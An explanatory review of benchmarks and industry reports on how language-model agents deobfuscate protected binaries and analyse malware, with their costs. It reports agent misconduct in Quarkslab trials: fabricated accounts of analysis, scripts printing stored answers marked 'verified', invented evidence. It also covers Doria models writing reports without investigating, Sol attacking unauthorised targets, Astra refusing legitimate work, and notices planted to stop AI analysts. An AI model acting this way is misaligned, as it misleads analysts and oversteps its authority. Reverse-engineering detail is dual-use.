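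When the address was encrypted, detection fell to almost nothing for all five models, even though each file also contained the key and the decryption routine. XOR with a short key, which anyone who has the key can undo at once, reduced detection about as much as AES-256, a strong modern cipher. The models seem to have failed because they could only read the program's text. A human analyst would run the decryption routine and look at the result, and an agent with a JavaScript interpreter could do the same. The models were also old by the time the results appeared in May 2026. They included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from 2024.

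When models could not find an address, they sometimes invented one, and 206 times they gave 192.168.17.101. That address is in a range reserved for private networks, so it can't be a criminal's server on the public Internet. A company that added it to a block list without checking might cut off one of its own machines. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro invented an indicator in 4.8 per cent of queries, while the other four models did so in less than 0.25 per cent.

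### Single functions from binaries

Binaries are harder because they lack most of the names and structure that a model would use as clues. Tkachenko and colleagues used OLLVM to obfuscate their 15-line function in four ways: fake branches, control-flow flattening, instruction substitution (which replaces simple operations with longer equivalents), and all three combined. They gave models the raw processor instructions of each version and rated how much human help each model needed, from 0 (none) to 5 (so wrong that an expert would have to start again).

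Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It recognised the fake branches without help and needed only hints with instruction substitution, where every other model needed an expert to rework its answer or did worse. GPT-4.5, o1 and Grok 3 undid flattening without help. No model could recover the version with all three transformations.

Tkachenko and colleagues conclude that sophisticated protection still works against advanced models. They work for Promon, a Norwegian firm that sells software protection, so the conclusion suits their employer. It also rests on a single function and on models from March 2025. Another company, Quarkslab, had already published a detailed solution to the same exercise. The models may have seen it in training, which makes their failure on the combined version more striking. The researchers' ranking of techniques is less convincing, because they class fake branches as less resistant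 than flattening, but by their own ratings six of the eight models needed less help with flattening.

BinDeObfBench, the test behind *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, is much broader. The researchers took 2,092 programs and applied every possible combination of six transformations, 63 in all, for four processor families. The models received decompiled code, which will not run, so an execution test was impossible. The researchers used a similarity score for meaning instead:

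meaning score = 0.55 × similarity of embeddings + 0.45 × overlap of features

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a piece of text. The features include function calls, inputs and return values. The score is a reasonable guide to whether two functions are similar, but a score of 70 per cent doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the functions are correct.

The weakness of the meaning score is that a model can do well on it by changing very little. The researchers also scored the obfuscated code before any model had touched it, and code with fake branches got 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), cut the effort of reading that code by 63 per cent, but its version scored 69.4 per cent for meaning, slightly below the untouched code. With instruction substitution, the untouched code scored 86.2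 per cent, DeepSeek-R1's version 81.6 per cent and GPT-4o's 79.0 per cent. Qwen3's version scored 87.5 per cent but was almost as complicated as the original.

The researchers also obfuscated 500 functions from public collections of malware source code. Reasoning models made these nearly 60 per cent less complex. A much smaller model, fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of deobfuscation, preserved the meaning best. The researchers had made its training examples from the same collection of programs as the test, but from different functions, so the examples probably contained similar obfuscation. Its advantage disappeared when they applied all six transformations at once. DeepSeek-R1 then kept 62.9 per cent of the meaning by their score, and the fine-tuned model 58.3 per cent. Training on known transformations seems to help most when malware authors use few of them at once, and less than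 reasoning when they combine many.

### SRE-Bench: whole programs and professional tools

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, August 2026) introduces SRE-Bench, a test that is closer to a reverse engineer's real work. It consists of 19 private programs averaging about 16,900 lines, and experts spent more than 5,000 hours building it. The programs include games, file compressors, network software, firmware (the software built into devices) and simulated malware. The researchers compiled them in different ways and protected many of them with combinations of 44 anti-analysis measures, such as encrypting code until the moment it runs and detecting debuggers. This produced 262 binaries with six tasks each, for a total of 1,572. The models worked as agents, with a disassembler, a decompiler, a debugger and other standard tools.

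The agents had to apply what they learned by writing working programs. For a compressor, they had to write a matching decompressor that restored files byte for byte. The malware imitates six kinds of attack, including ransomware and cryptocurrency mining, without doing real damage. The agents had to write a tool to clean up after it. They earned a point only if the tool removed all traces of one kind of attack, stopped it from coming back and left harmless files alone, so a tool that deleted everything scored zero.

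### Recognising a program instead of analysing it

A language model may have read a public program's source code during training. If researchers compile that program for a test, the model can recognise it and recall what it does. This problem, called training-data contamination, matters a great deal in reverse engineering because an analyst with even a rough idea of a program's purpose knows what to look for.

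Spence and colleagues therefore wrote everything from scratch, including the protections, and have not released the binaries. Other researchers can submit a model for them to test. While building the programs, they also had agents look for shortcuts. In one early version, an agent found a hidden feature by searching for its name, which the programmers had left in the file as readable text, so they removed the name.

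To test whether these precautions mattered, the researchers gave two models the same kind of task with three compressors, each compiled in eight ways without protection.

| Compressor | Origin | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Newly written, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gzip variant | Public program with about 200 changed lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
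| RevCompress | Newly written, full size | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Both models solved the gzip variant in about ten minutes for two or three dollars. RevCompress took more than an hour and a half and cost $24 to $31. A test of only small programs or only familiar ones would have shown no difference between the models. The experiment doesn't completely separate memory from difficulty, because RevCompress's compression method is also more elaborate than gzip's.

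### How the models scored

In the main comparison, each model had up to 500 steps and six hours per binary, and its developer's usual restrictions on cybersecurity work stayed in place. The average score is the share of the six tasks that a model completed, and a binary counts as fully solved only if the model completed all six.

| Model | Binaries with a gradable result (of 262) | Average score | Fully solved |
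|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 92.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 61.4% | 31.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 43.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 31.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 3.4% | 0% |

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, described the task as "far from solved" when GPT-5.6 Sol was the leading model. GPT-6 Astra made that judgement out of date within weeks. The improvement was largest on the simulated malware, where the average score out of 6 was 2.06 for Sol, 0.19 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.72 for Astra.

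Astra's percentages leave out the 81 binaries for which it produced no gradable result, largely because it refused the work on safety grounds. None of its runs on games or firmware produced a grade. If all 81 binaries count as failures, it fully solved 57 per cent of the 262 binaries. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a public leaderboard for the same test, counts missing results as zero. Sol's average for firmware is 5.00 out of 6 on that basis, but 6.00 if only graded runs count.

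OpenAI and Anthropic, whose employees are among the paper's authors, also ran five models with no safety restrictions or spending limit. This shows what the models can do when they don't refuse. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0 per cent of the binaries at the first attempt and 99.2 per cent in at least one of four attempts. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same figures. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1 per cent at the first attempt and 98.1 per cent within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.8 per cent at the first attempt, up from 31.5 per cent in the main comparison.

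A model's score depends partly on its set-up. Sol solved 5.8 per cent of the binaries with its reasoning time set to medium, compared with 55.8 per cent at the maximum. Opus 5.5's overall score rose from 76.3 to 82.1 per cent when the researchers added one sentence to the instructions explaining how they would mark the malware clean-up.

Reaching 99.2 per cent also requires somebody to tell which of the four attempts is right. In the test, a grader with access to the answers did this. Astra solved 191 binaries on all four attempts and failed two on all four, but for the other 69 it gave both right and wrong answers. An analyst with new malware has no answer key, and would have to test each answer or risk acting on a wrong one.

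### What protection and missing names did

Spence and colleagues compared protected and unprotected versions of programs they had compiled in the same way. Protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 points out of 6 to 2.50. Claude Fable 5.1's average fell from 5.33, one of the best results on unprotected code, to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10 points, although each point cost about one and a half times as much.

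Protection mattered less when the models had no budget limit. Without a limit, Sol solved 64 per cent of the unprotected binaries at the first attempt, and 44 to 50 per cent of the binaries under each of the eight combinations of protection. Against models of that strength, protection works partly by using up the time and money available for analysis.

The researchers also removed symbols, the names of functions and variables that compilers sometimes leave in a binary. Without them, the four weakest models' scores on unprotected programs fell by 50 to 71 per cent. Scores for Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 fell by 10 to 15 per cent, and Astra's did not fall. Weaker models apparently rely on names, as human readers do, while the strongest can work from the instructions alone. Compiler optimisation, which rearranges code to make it faster and has traditionally made it harder for humans to analyse,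 hardly affected the four strongest models.

In one experiment, researchers used notices in protected programs to ask AI analysts to stop. Capable models immediately recognised that the notices did nothing. In one set-up, a notice even helped a model find the protected code.

### Which kinds of obfuscation still resist

These tests differ too much in design for their percentages to be compared. *CrackMeBench* (2026), another recent test, consists of 20 small puzzles, such as working out the password a program will accept. Its programs average 36 lines, by Spence and colleagues' count.

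| Test | What the model received | Could it run tools? | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Short scripts | No | Parsing, correct output, simpler code |
| Morales and colleagues | Scripts of about 110 lines | No | The right address |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | One 15-line function, compiled | No, but people gave hints | Little human help |
| *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* | Single decompiled functions | No | Similar meaning, simpler code |
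| *CrackMeBench* | Small compiled puzzles | Yes | A valid solution |
| Spence and colleagues | Whole programs, often protected | Yes | Working tools and other checkable results |

Encryption is the clearest obstacle for a model that can only read code, followed by dense combinations of simpler transformations. Both results come mostly from models that were already one or two years old. Nobody has shown that a current model would fail the same tests, and the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench suggests that older models' failures don't reliably predict how newer models will perform.

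Tools remove much of the advantage of encryption, because an agent can let the program decrypt itself. On SRE-Bench, packing and debugger detection still defeated most models in the main comparison, but not Astra. Without safety restrictions, Astra solved between 83 and 91 per cent of binaries at the first attempt under each combination of protections, and 89 per cent of unprotected binaries. It did worst on the games, which each hide six behaviours, some of which depend on information scattered across several parts of the program. It fully solved only 36 per cent of the games written in Rust at the first attempt, but 94 per cent within four attempts. For the best models, a program's size and complexity may therefore now be a bigger obstacle than the protections added to it.

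SRE-Bench leaves some strong techniques largely untested. Its protection suite uses virtualisation mainly to hide the routine that unpacks the program, while commercial protectors can also virtualise the program's own logic. Some of the 19 programs contain small virtual machines, but Spence and colleagues do not report separate results for them. The protections also stayed the same throughout the test, whereas malware authors can adapt theirs.

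These results do not include GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI has since produced. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured whether the two models could break into a simulated company network, which is a different skill from undoing obfuscation. SRE-Bench may be too easy to show much improvement in new models, since GPT-6 Astra solved all but two of its 262 binaries at least once in four attempts.

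## What does AI analysis of protected code cost, and when does it fail?

The best results on SRE-Bench came from models with no spending limit. A security company receives thousands of suspicious files a day and must decide how much to spend analysing each one and checking the answer.

### What Elastic paid to solve a protected puzzle

*The Cost of Understanding*, Elastic Security Labs' account of a one-week project in April 2026, gives the most detailed published costs. Elastic sells security software and runs automated systems for analysing malware, so it has a practical interest in the cost of analysing it in bulk. Its researchers wrote a small, harmless program that accepts only one eight-character password. They kept one unprotected copy, used Tigress to protect 21 others in different ways, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find the password in each. The model had a decompiler and could write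 scripts, but it was limited to static analysis, which meant it could not run the program.

A second copy of the model supervised each attempt, marked the result out of six, and stopped attempts that were getting nowhere. Two of the 22 attempts hung for technical reasons. The model solved eight of the other 20. These are some of the results:

| Protection | Solved? | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
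| None | Yes | $0.43 | 2 minutes |
| Mixed Boolean-arithmetic | Yes | $0.47 | 2 minutes |
| Flattening | Yes | $1.27 | 7 minutes |
| Flattening and mixed Boolean-arithmetic | Yes | $1.47 | 8 minutes |
| Virtualisation and mixed Boolean-arithmetic | Yes | $3.85 | 19 minutes |
| Virtualisation | Yes | $6.00 | 25 minutes |
| Code generated as the program runs | No | $5.90 | 32 minutes |
| Two layers of virtualisation | No | At least $6 | Stopped |

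The model solved the unprotected puzzle, four of the six with a single transformation, three of the six with a pair, and none of the seven with heavier combinations. The success rates are therefore 100, 67, 50 and 0 per cent. Elastic Security Labs gives 12.5, 50, 38.5 and 0 per cent, which are each group's share of the eight successes, though they look like success rates. The 38.5 should be 37.5.

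The model often made partial progress. When the program generated its code as it ran, the model recognised the mechanism but could not recover the numbers it needed to work out the password. With two layers of virtualisation, it worked out the outer invented processor but used most of its budget doing so. The supervisor stopped ten of the 12 failed attempts when the model was making no progress after a few dollars, so it is unclear whether the model would have succeeded with more. Elastic's researchers think a larger budget and a little guidance might have been enough.

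The researchers then repeated six of the solved protected puzzles with Tigress's most aggressive settings, and the model solved all six again. The total cost rose by half, from $14.14 to $21.24. Most of the increase came from the puzzle that combined flattening with mixed Boolean-arithmetic, which went from $1.47 and eight minutes to $6.60 and 35 minutes. They think this is because the combination makes functions extremely long, whereas the parts of a Tigress virtual machine stay short and easy to analyse.

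Smaller differences may be chance, because the researchers made only one attempt at each version. Virtualisation alone cost more to analyse than virtualisation with a second transformation on top. The same unprotected puzzle cost $0.43 the first time and $0.36 the second.

### The cost of a correct answer

Elastic Security Labs reports that successful attempts cost $2.39 on average and failed ones $4.83. The costs in its table average $2.03 for successes and about $4.43 for failures, but the failure average is too low because the table gives only minimum costs for the attempts that the supervisor stopped. Either way, a failure costs about twice as much as a success. All 20 attempts together cost at least $69, or about $8.70 per solved puzzle. Excluding the unprotected puzzle raises the cost per solved puzzle to nearly $10.

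A full account also includes the work of checking:

cost per correct answer = (cost of all attempts + cost of checking) / number of correct answers

A password takes almost no time to check, because anyone can type it in, but a description of unfamiliar malware takes longer. Suppose an analyst spends 15 minutes checking each answer, at a cost of $20. If the model reports its 12 failures, the analyst checks only the eight claimed successes, and each correct answer costs about $29. If the model gives a confident wrong answer whenever it fails, the analyst has to check all 20 answers, and each correct one costs about $59. The model accounts for less than $9 of either figure.

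Human analysis is expensive too. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. Neither the people nor the models could run the programs. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the ten best people. These three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the ten best people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. The other six models did worse, so a company would have to choose its model carefully to save this time.

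Larger programs cost more to analyse. Elastic's puzzle is only a few dozen lines long, while SRE-Bench programs average about 16,900. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), an earlier page about SRE-Bench, lists one model's costs as about $7 to $137 per program. Most of the expensive attempts were on protected programs that the model never fully solved, but the most expensive was on an unprotected file compressor, where the model completed all six tasks.

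A program can also be too long for a model to process at once. The limit is measured in tokens, the word fragments that developers also use to set prices. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that, even after decompilation, between 1.9 and 39.1 per cent exceeded a limit of a million tokens, depending on the type of program. An agent can read such programs in pieces, but it then has to decide which pieces matter.

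*The Mythos Era* (Bear, 2026) reports a much larger effect of protection. Claude Opus 4.7 used 970 times as many tokens on a protected application as on the unprotected version, then recommended giving up without having found a vulnerability. By comparison, Elastic's virtualised puzzle cost 14 times as much to analyse as the unprotected one. Bear works for Thales, which sells software protection and benefits from such a result, but commercial protection may well be much stronger than Tigress.

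### Whether a bigger budget helps

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking competitions. It scored each attempt on eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the answer. Agents usually extracted the program's structure but then got stuck on understanding what it did. More money, persistence or reasoning fixed few of the failures, and more expensive models were not reliably better.

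Extra spending looks more worthwhile on SRE-Bench, where OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 56 per cent of the programs at the first attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. The two findings may be compatible, because a new attempt has a chance of avoiding a mistake that a longer one may only prolong. Nishizaka and colleagues found that agents often stuck to a bad plan after repeated setbacks, or treated an early guess as a fact and explained away the evidence against it.

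### Going around the protection

Elastic's model had to understand the protected code because the model could not run it. An agent that can run code can often get the answer more easily.

In early 2026, a customer told Quarkslab, which sells software protection, that language models had made obfuscation obsolete. The customer had seen a model recover hidden text from a protected library of its own. In an August post, Salim (2026) describes the couple of weeks of trials that followed, in which AI agents used Claude Opus 4.6 in most sessions and Opus 5 in the later ones. The agents had to recover text hidden in two programs. One contained three short messages, and the other contained six encrypted messages and displayed one only if the user entered the right identifier. Quarkslab built several versions of each program, from unprotected to heavily protected.

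The agents worked in much the same way each time. They found the encrypted text and the routine that decrypted it, copied that routine into a script, and ran the script. If the routine was too complicated to copy, they ran the program in an emulator or on a real device. They did not need to understand the fake branches and flattened code around the routine. Salim never saw an agent defeat a protection; instead, the agents "routed around every one of them". Recovering text from protected code took about 45 minutes on average.

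One session was a partial exception, because the agent deobfuscated a single formula. It copied out a mixed Boolean-arithmetic formula and discovered that the result was the same for every input, so it could replace the formula with a constant.

Salim concludes that language models have not broken obfuscation, because the agents never deobfuscated the programs. That conclusion serves the commercial interest of a company that sells obfuscation, and it doesn't fully address the concern of the customer, who wanted the text to stay secret. The trials were also informal and Salim gives no success rates, so the 45 minutes is only a rough guide.

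Nishizaka and colleagues ran a more systematic test in December 2025. They gave three agents 24 puzzles from that year's hacking competitions, along with debuggers, emulators and up to three attempts at each puzzle. Claude Code and Codex, which run from a command line, solved between 58 and 71 per cent and took less than an hour on each one they solved. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 79 per cent but needed more than four hours for one of them. The agents bypassed packing by copying the unpacked code from memory. When a puzzle used an invented processor, they often wrote their own emulator or disassembler for it, and they solved six of the eight such puzzles this way. So agents can analyse some protections even when they find no way to bypass them.

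Bypassing the protection is often enough for defenders. An analyst can decrypt the address of a criminal's server and block it without having a readable copy of the malware. But the analyst won't know what the malware will do next month, or which files it steals when it finds a particular program installed. Learning everything it can do still requires reading the rest of the code.

Static-only tests such as Elastic's therefore probably understate what agents can do. Running the puzzle would have produced the hidden code that the model failed to reconstruct in the just-in-time versions, which generate their code as they run. It would not have revealed the password directly, because the program only checks guesses. Elastic Security Labs similarly concluded from a separate experiment with AI-written obfuscation that the agents' tools limited them more than their reasoning did.

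### Reports of work that never happened

An agent that looks for the easiest route to an answer may also skip the analysis. In one Quarkslab trial, the researchers had accidentally left the answers in the agent's workspace. The agent found them, returned the correct text, and wrote a fluent account of a decryption it had never carried out. In another trial, an agent was supposed to work out how an Android app proved its identity to a server. After several failures, it found that the server was running on the same computer and took what it needed from there.

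Some of the scripts that agents handed in were also misleading. The notes at the top of one described an emulator that would reveal the hidden text, but the script contained no emulator and just printed the answer. According to the session log, the agent had found the answer by a different method. Other scripts printed a stored answer if the real method failed, and labelled it "verified". Sometimes the agent had taken that answer from an earlier session on a similar program. The text was correct in all these cases, so a test that checked only the answer would have counted them as successes.

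In several sessions, agents also described the harmless test program as spyware or remotely controlled malware, and sometimes made up evidence for this. Quarkslab's protection includes code that checks whether someone is watching the program, which can resemble malware. According to Salim, the agents' reports sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

Doria and colleagues saw a cruder version of this problem. Of the 90 attempts in their main experiment, 17 scored zero. In 12 of those 17, the model used its tools at most twice to investigate the program but still wrote a full report. Only open-weight models did this. Companies that run open-weight models to save money, or to keep samples on their own computers, may therefore need to check the reports more carefully.

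A model may also reproduce an answer from its training data. Benkraouda and colleagues found that models could give the secret answers to some puzzles from picoCTF, a student competition, from the descriptions alone. When the researchers renamed or reworded the puzzles, the models still solved most of those they had solved before, so memorization does not explain every success.

In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser (2026) recommends hiding earlier reports from the AI agent because it may reuse their conclusions. He lets the agent plan the work and run the tools, but says a human analyst should always verify the findings and take responsibility for them.

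Newer models may be more honest. When OpenAI gave its models very difficult or impossible security tasks without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something outside its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On OpenAI's internal test for made-up statements, where a lower score is better, Astra scored 4.2 per cent and Sol 12.2 per cent. OpenAI was testing its own products, and these tests do not measure the accuracy of Astra's malware reports.

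### One important sample or thousands a day

Spending $137 and several hours to understand a piece of malware is easy to justify after an attack on a hospital, but may be too much for each file when files arrive by the thousand. Elastic Security Labs concludes that obfuscation still works against automated systems that have to keep costs low and process as many samples as possible.

Vals AI cites a figure of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day. Analysing all of them at $8.70 each would cost more than $6 million a day, but most don't need to be analysed individually. If only 2 per cent did, as in the earlier invented example, the cost would be about $127,000 a day, shared among the world's security companies. At $50 per sample, which is closer to the cost of an SRE-Bench program, analysing that 2 per cent would cost $732,000 a day.

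A company could also limit what it spends on each sample. With a limit of $2, Elastic's model would still have solved six of the 20 puzzles, and the company would have spent less than $6 per solution, including failed attempts. The limit saves money mainly by ending hopeless attempts early. But malware authors then only need to make the analysis cost more than the limit. Tigress's stronger settings would have done this to one of the six puzzles, which the model could still solve for $6.60. The company could pass such samples to a better model or a human analyst, but only if there were few enough of them.

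Lower prices would make higher limits affordable. A price cut of one third would cancel out the average cost increase that Elastic saw with the stronger settings, and a cut of nearly four fifths would cancel out the largest. The price of a given level of ability has tended to fall as new models appear, but the most capable models are still expensive. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens that GPT-6 Astra reads and $50 per million that it writes. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) describes a study in which each model used 100 million to 500 million tokens on 104 binaries, or roughly one to five million per binary. Even if all of these were charged at Astra's standard price for reading, the cost would be about $10 to $48 per binary. Discounts for text that a model reads repeatedly could reduce this considerably.

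Newer models are a stronger reason to doubt that Elastic's conclusion will last. Elastic tested Claude Opus 4.6, and by autumn 2026 both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could solve most of SRE-Bench's much larger programs, including protected ones. Elastic's seven unsolved combinations are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do, especially if those models can also run the code. Its cost figures may now be too high or too low, since a better model may cost more per token but waste fewer tokens.

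Cheaper models would not remove the cost of checking. In the earlier example, where wrong answers look like correct ones and each check costs $20, a correct answer would still cost $50 even if the model were free. Companies can automate some checks, for instance by comparing the server address in a report with the one the malware contacts in a sandbox. A claim that the malware does nothing else is much harder to check this way.

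## How much has AI helped analysts with real malware?

Real malware has no known correct answer to compare against, so analysts have to check a model's work themselves. The abstract of the Black Hat talk *Pay Attention to the Clue* (2025) says they should trace every step the model took and understand why it reached its conclusion. In *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an analyst at the German antivirus company G DATA complains about AI-written reports that are convincing and win praise online but are full of mistakes. Some security researchers admit that they paste obfuscated code into a chatbot and treat the answer as fact, even though they know it may be partly made up.

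Most published successes come from security companies, which choose the cases and sell related products. The main controlled study of people working with models used harmless programs without obfuscation. The companies report large savings for their experts, while the study found almost none.

### XLoader

XLoader is malware that steals information and can install other malware. Its developers release new versions regularly, and each major one tends to break the scripts that analysts wrote to extract server addresses from the previous one. Many of its functions stay encrypted until just before they run and are re-encrypted soon afterwards, so its code is mostly unreadable in a copy of the computer's memory. XLoader also hides its real servers among dozens of decoys, so analysts can't easily identify them from its network traffic.

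*Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes how researchers at Check Point, an Israeli security company, used GPT-5 to analyse the new version 8.0 of XLoader. They exported the program's code and other data from IDA Pro, a widely used disassembler and decompiler, and uploaded them to ChatGPT, where the model could write scripts and run them on the file. When they needed data from the running program, they connected the model to a debugger.

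| Task | Recorded time | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unpack the program | 39 minutes | Adapt the script for other versions |
| Decrypt 101 functions | Not recorded | Find missing parts of keys, point out signs of another encryption method, split the work into steps |
| Identify disguised calls to Windows | 55 minutes | Test the scripts and report errors, ten times |
| Decrypt 175 strings | 20 minutes | Very little |
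| Decrypt 16 of 64 server addresses | 48 minutes | Find two keys that the model had missed |

The recorded times add up to about two hours and 40 minutes. They leave out decrypting the functions, which Bukhteyev calls the most complex and time-consuming stage, and some of the time people spent writing instructions and testing scripts. He concludes that work that once took days now takes hours. That is plausible, but nobody at Check Point did the same job without a model, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

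The model made some mistakes of the kind seen in laboratory trials. It invented keys that XLoader calculates only while running. When a wrong key produced a nonsense string, the model re-encoded the string to look like text. The researchers then told it to quote the exact line of code behind every number, and to report a failure instead of tidying up the output.

They could also check most results directly. They compared the model's keys with values captured in the debugger, and a correctly decrypted function had to contain certain markers at its beginning and end. Decryption suits this kind of checking because a wrong key usually produces gibberish, but a description of what a function is for can't be checked this way.

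Even a correctly decrypted address may not belong to a criminal. One of the 16 addresses that Check Point published belongs to Avvo, a directory of American lawyers, and is presumably a decoy.

### Project Ire

At Check Point, people chose each question and stepped in when the model got stuck. Microsoft's Project Ire is an agent that works alone. It receives a file with no information about its origin, examines it with decompilers and other tools, and decides whether it is malicious. It records the evidence for each finding for people to review, and a separate tool checks the claims in the final report against that record. In one case, Ire wrongly identified part of a program as a defence against debuggers, and the checking tool marked the claim as unsupported.

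Microsoft's 2025 announcement, *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, gives results from two tests. In the table, precision is the share of flagged files that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that Ire flagged.

| Files | Precision | Recall | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 difficult files | 89% | 26% | 4% |

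The difficult files are the better test. Microsoft's other automatic tools had failed to classify them, so they still needed review by human experts. The files also dated from after the models' training, so the models could not have memorised them.

The three percentages for the difficult files imply that about 55 per cent of them were malicious. Ire therefore caught roughly 580 malicious files, missed about 1,640 and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless ones. If Microsoft had trusted every flag, its experts would have had about 650 fewer files to read, a reduction of around one sixth. They would still have had to read the rest, because about 49 per cent of the unflagged files were malicious, only slightly less than in the whole set.

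Precision also depends on how common malware is among the files. Suppose Ire examined 100,000 files, only 1,000 of them malicious, and its other rates stayed the same. It would catch 260 malicious files and flag 3,960 harmless ones, so only about 6 per cent of the files it flagged would be malicious. A system with these error rates is useful for a queue of files that already look suspicious, but not for scanning everything on a computer. The models behind these results are more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better.

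Ire was also the first at Microsoft, ahead of any human analyst, to build a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking one malware sample from an advanced hacking group.

In 2026 Microsoft tested Ire on a variant of LOTUSLITE, a backdoor, which is a program that gives intruders continuing access to a computer. The security company Acronis had already described LOTUSLITE and tentatively linked it to a hacking group called Mustang Panda. The title of Microsoft's post, *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, slightly overstates Ire's role. Microsoft's researchers had found the file themselves by searching VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products, for programs that behaved as Acronis described, so they already had good reason to suspect it.

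Without that clue, and in a single run with no human help, Ire correctly classified the file as malicious and described how it installed itself, which commands it accepted and how it communicated with its server. Ire did not name LOTUSLITE. The researchers linked the file to it afterwards by comparing Ire's report with Acronis's, which also gave them an independent check on many of the details.

One function was named as if it controlled a network driver, but its code only made the malware start whenever the user logged in. Ire reported the name as suspicious and did not claim that the program intercepted network traffic. The file also contained a line of text attributing it to Mustang Panda. Microsoft's researchers did not conclude who wrote the malware, since anybody could have planted the line, and noted that such text could mislead an AI analyst.

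### Rebuilding a Turla backdoor

Intezer, another security company, tried to recover an entire malicious program as source code. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Intezer's researchers used agents to rebuild a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that Cisco's Talos research group attributes to the Russian hacking group Turla. GPT-5.6 Sol directed the work and made the engineering decisions, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 filled three other roles. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of code.

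The researchers decided in advance what would count as success. The code had to be readable enough to maintain, and it had to resemble source code a person might write. It also had to compile using only what the agents had written, include no third-party libraries, and behave exactly like the original.

The copy had nearly the same structure as the original. It was about 2 per cent larger, and BinDiff, a tool for comparing binaries, matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two files 92.8 per cent similar. Intezer's researchers warn that these figures measure only "shape", which would hardly change if, for example, the copy had the wrong server address. They checked behaviour separately by comparing each rebuilt function with the original in a readable translation of the machine code. This test is stricter, but it still compares code rather than running both programs.

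Intezer did not publish how long the work took or what it cost, so it is unclear how much work the agents saved. Most defenders also need much less than full source code, which would be most useful to an organisation that had found the backdoor on its network and wanted to know everything the intruders could have done with it. The method may work less well on heavily obfuscated malware, since, according to Zorz, Intezer recommends obfuscation to companies that want to make their software harder for AI agents to read.

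### Fast16: a long investigation

In July 2026 SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, published a test based on its investigation of Fast16, a Windows toolkit from 2005 that sabotages engineering software used to simulate nuclear weapons. Fast16 contains 101 rules that search other software for specific byte patterns and alter the matching code. To understand the toolkit, an analyst has to uncover several hidden components, work out what the rules do and identify the software they were meant to sabotage.

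Earlier models could not do this alone. According to the account reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, at best misidentified fast16 as a rootkit, which is malware that hides deep in the operating system. Most human analysts had made the same mistake at first. With help from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, however, someone less experienced could do in eight to ten hours what took an expert three weeks. This comparison probably overstates how much the models helped, because SentinelLABS already knew what the investigation had to find.

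The test has eight stages. Models first have to analyse fast16 and produce an annotated version of its code, with each claim tied to a particular place in the program. In later stages they receive software that fast16 might target, including some unsuitable programs, and have to decide what fast16 would do to it. They also have to weigh other researchers' claims, write a full report, and reconsider their conclusions when they receive new files. They have no network access, so they cannot look up the published findings.

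| Model | How far it got | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Never passed stage 1 | Did not combine its work into a complete result |
| GLM-5.2 (one run, $100 budget) | A decent attempt at stage 1 | Lost 113 functions and had to restore them |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Further than GPT-5.5, but did not finish | Declared work ready before fixing visible faults |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (three runs) | Completed all eight stages | Declared some work finished before reviewers found serious problems |

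The account names only GPT-5.6 Sol as having finished. A later webinar notice, SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), says that two of six model families finished and that both made real errors.

GPT-5.5 often did good detailed work, sometimes for a day or two without a break, but it couldn't combine all its findings. Sol also made mistakes, but it was better at repairing them. In one run, it tested fast16's rules on a larger collection of software and found that some of the rules matched parts of two unrelated engineering programs. From this it concluded that fast16 might be a general compatibility tool, not intended for sabotage.

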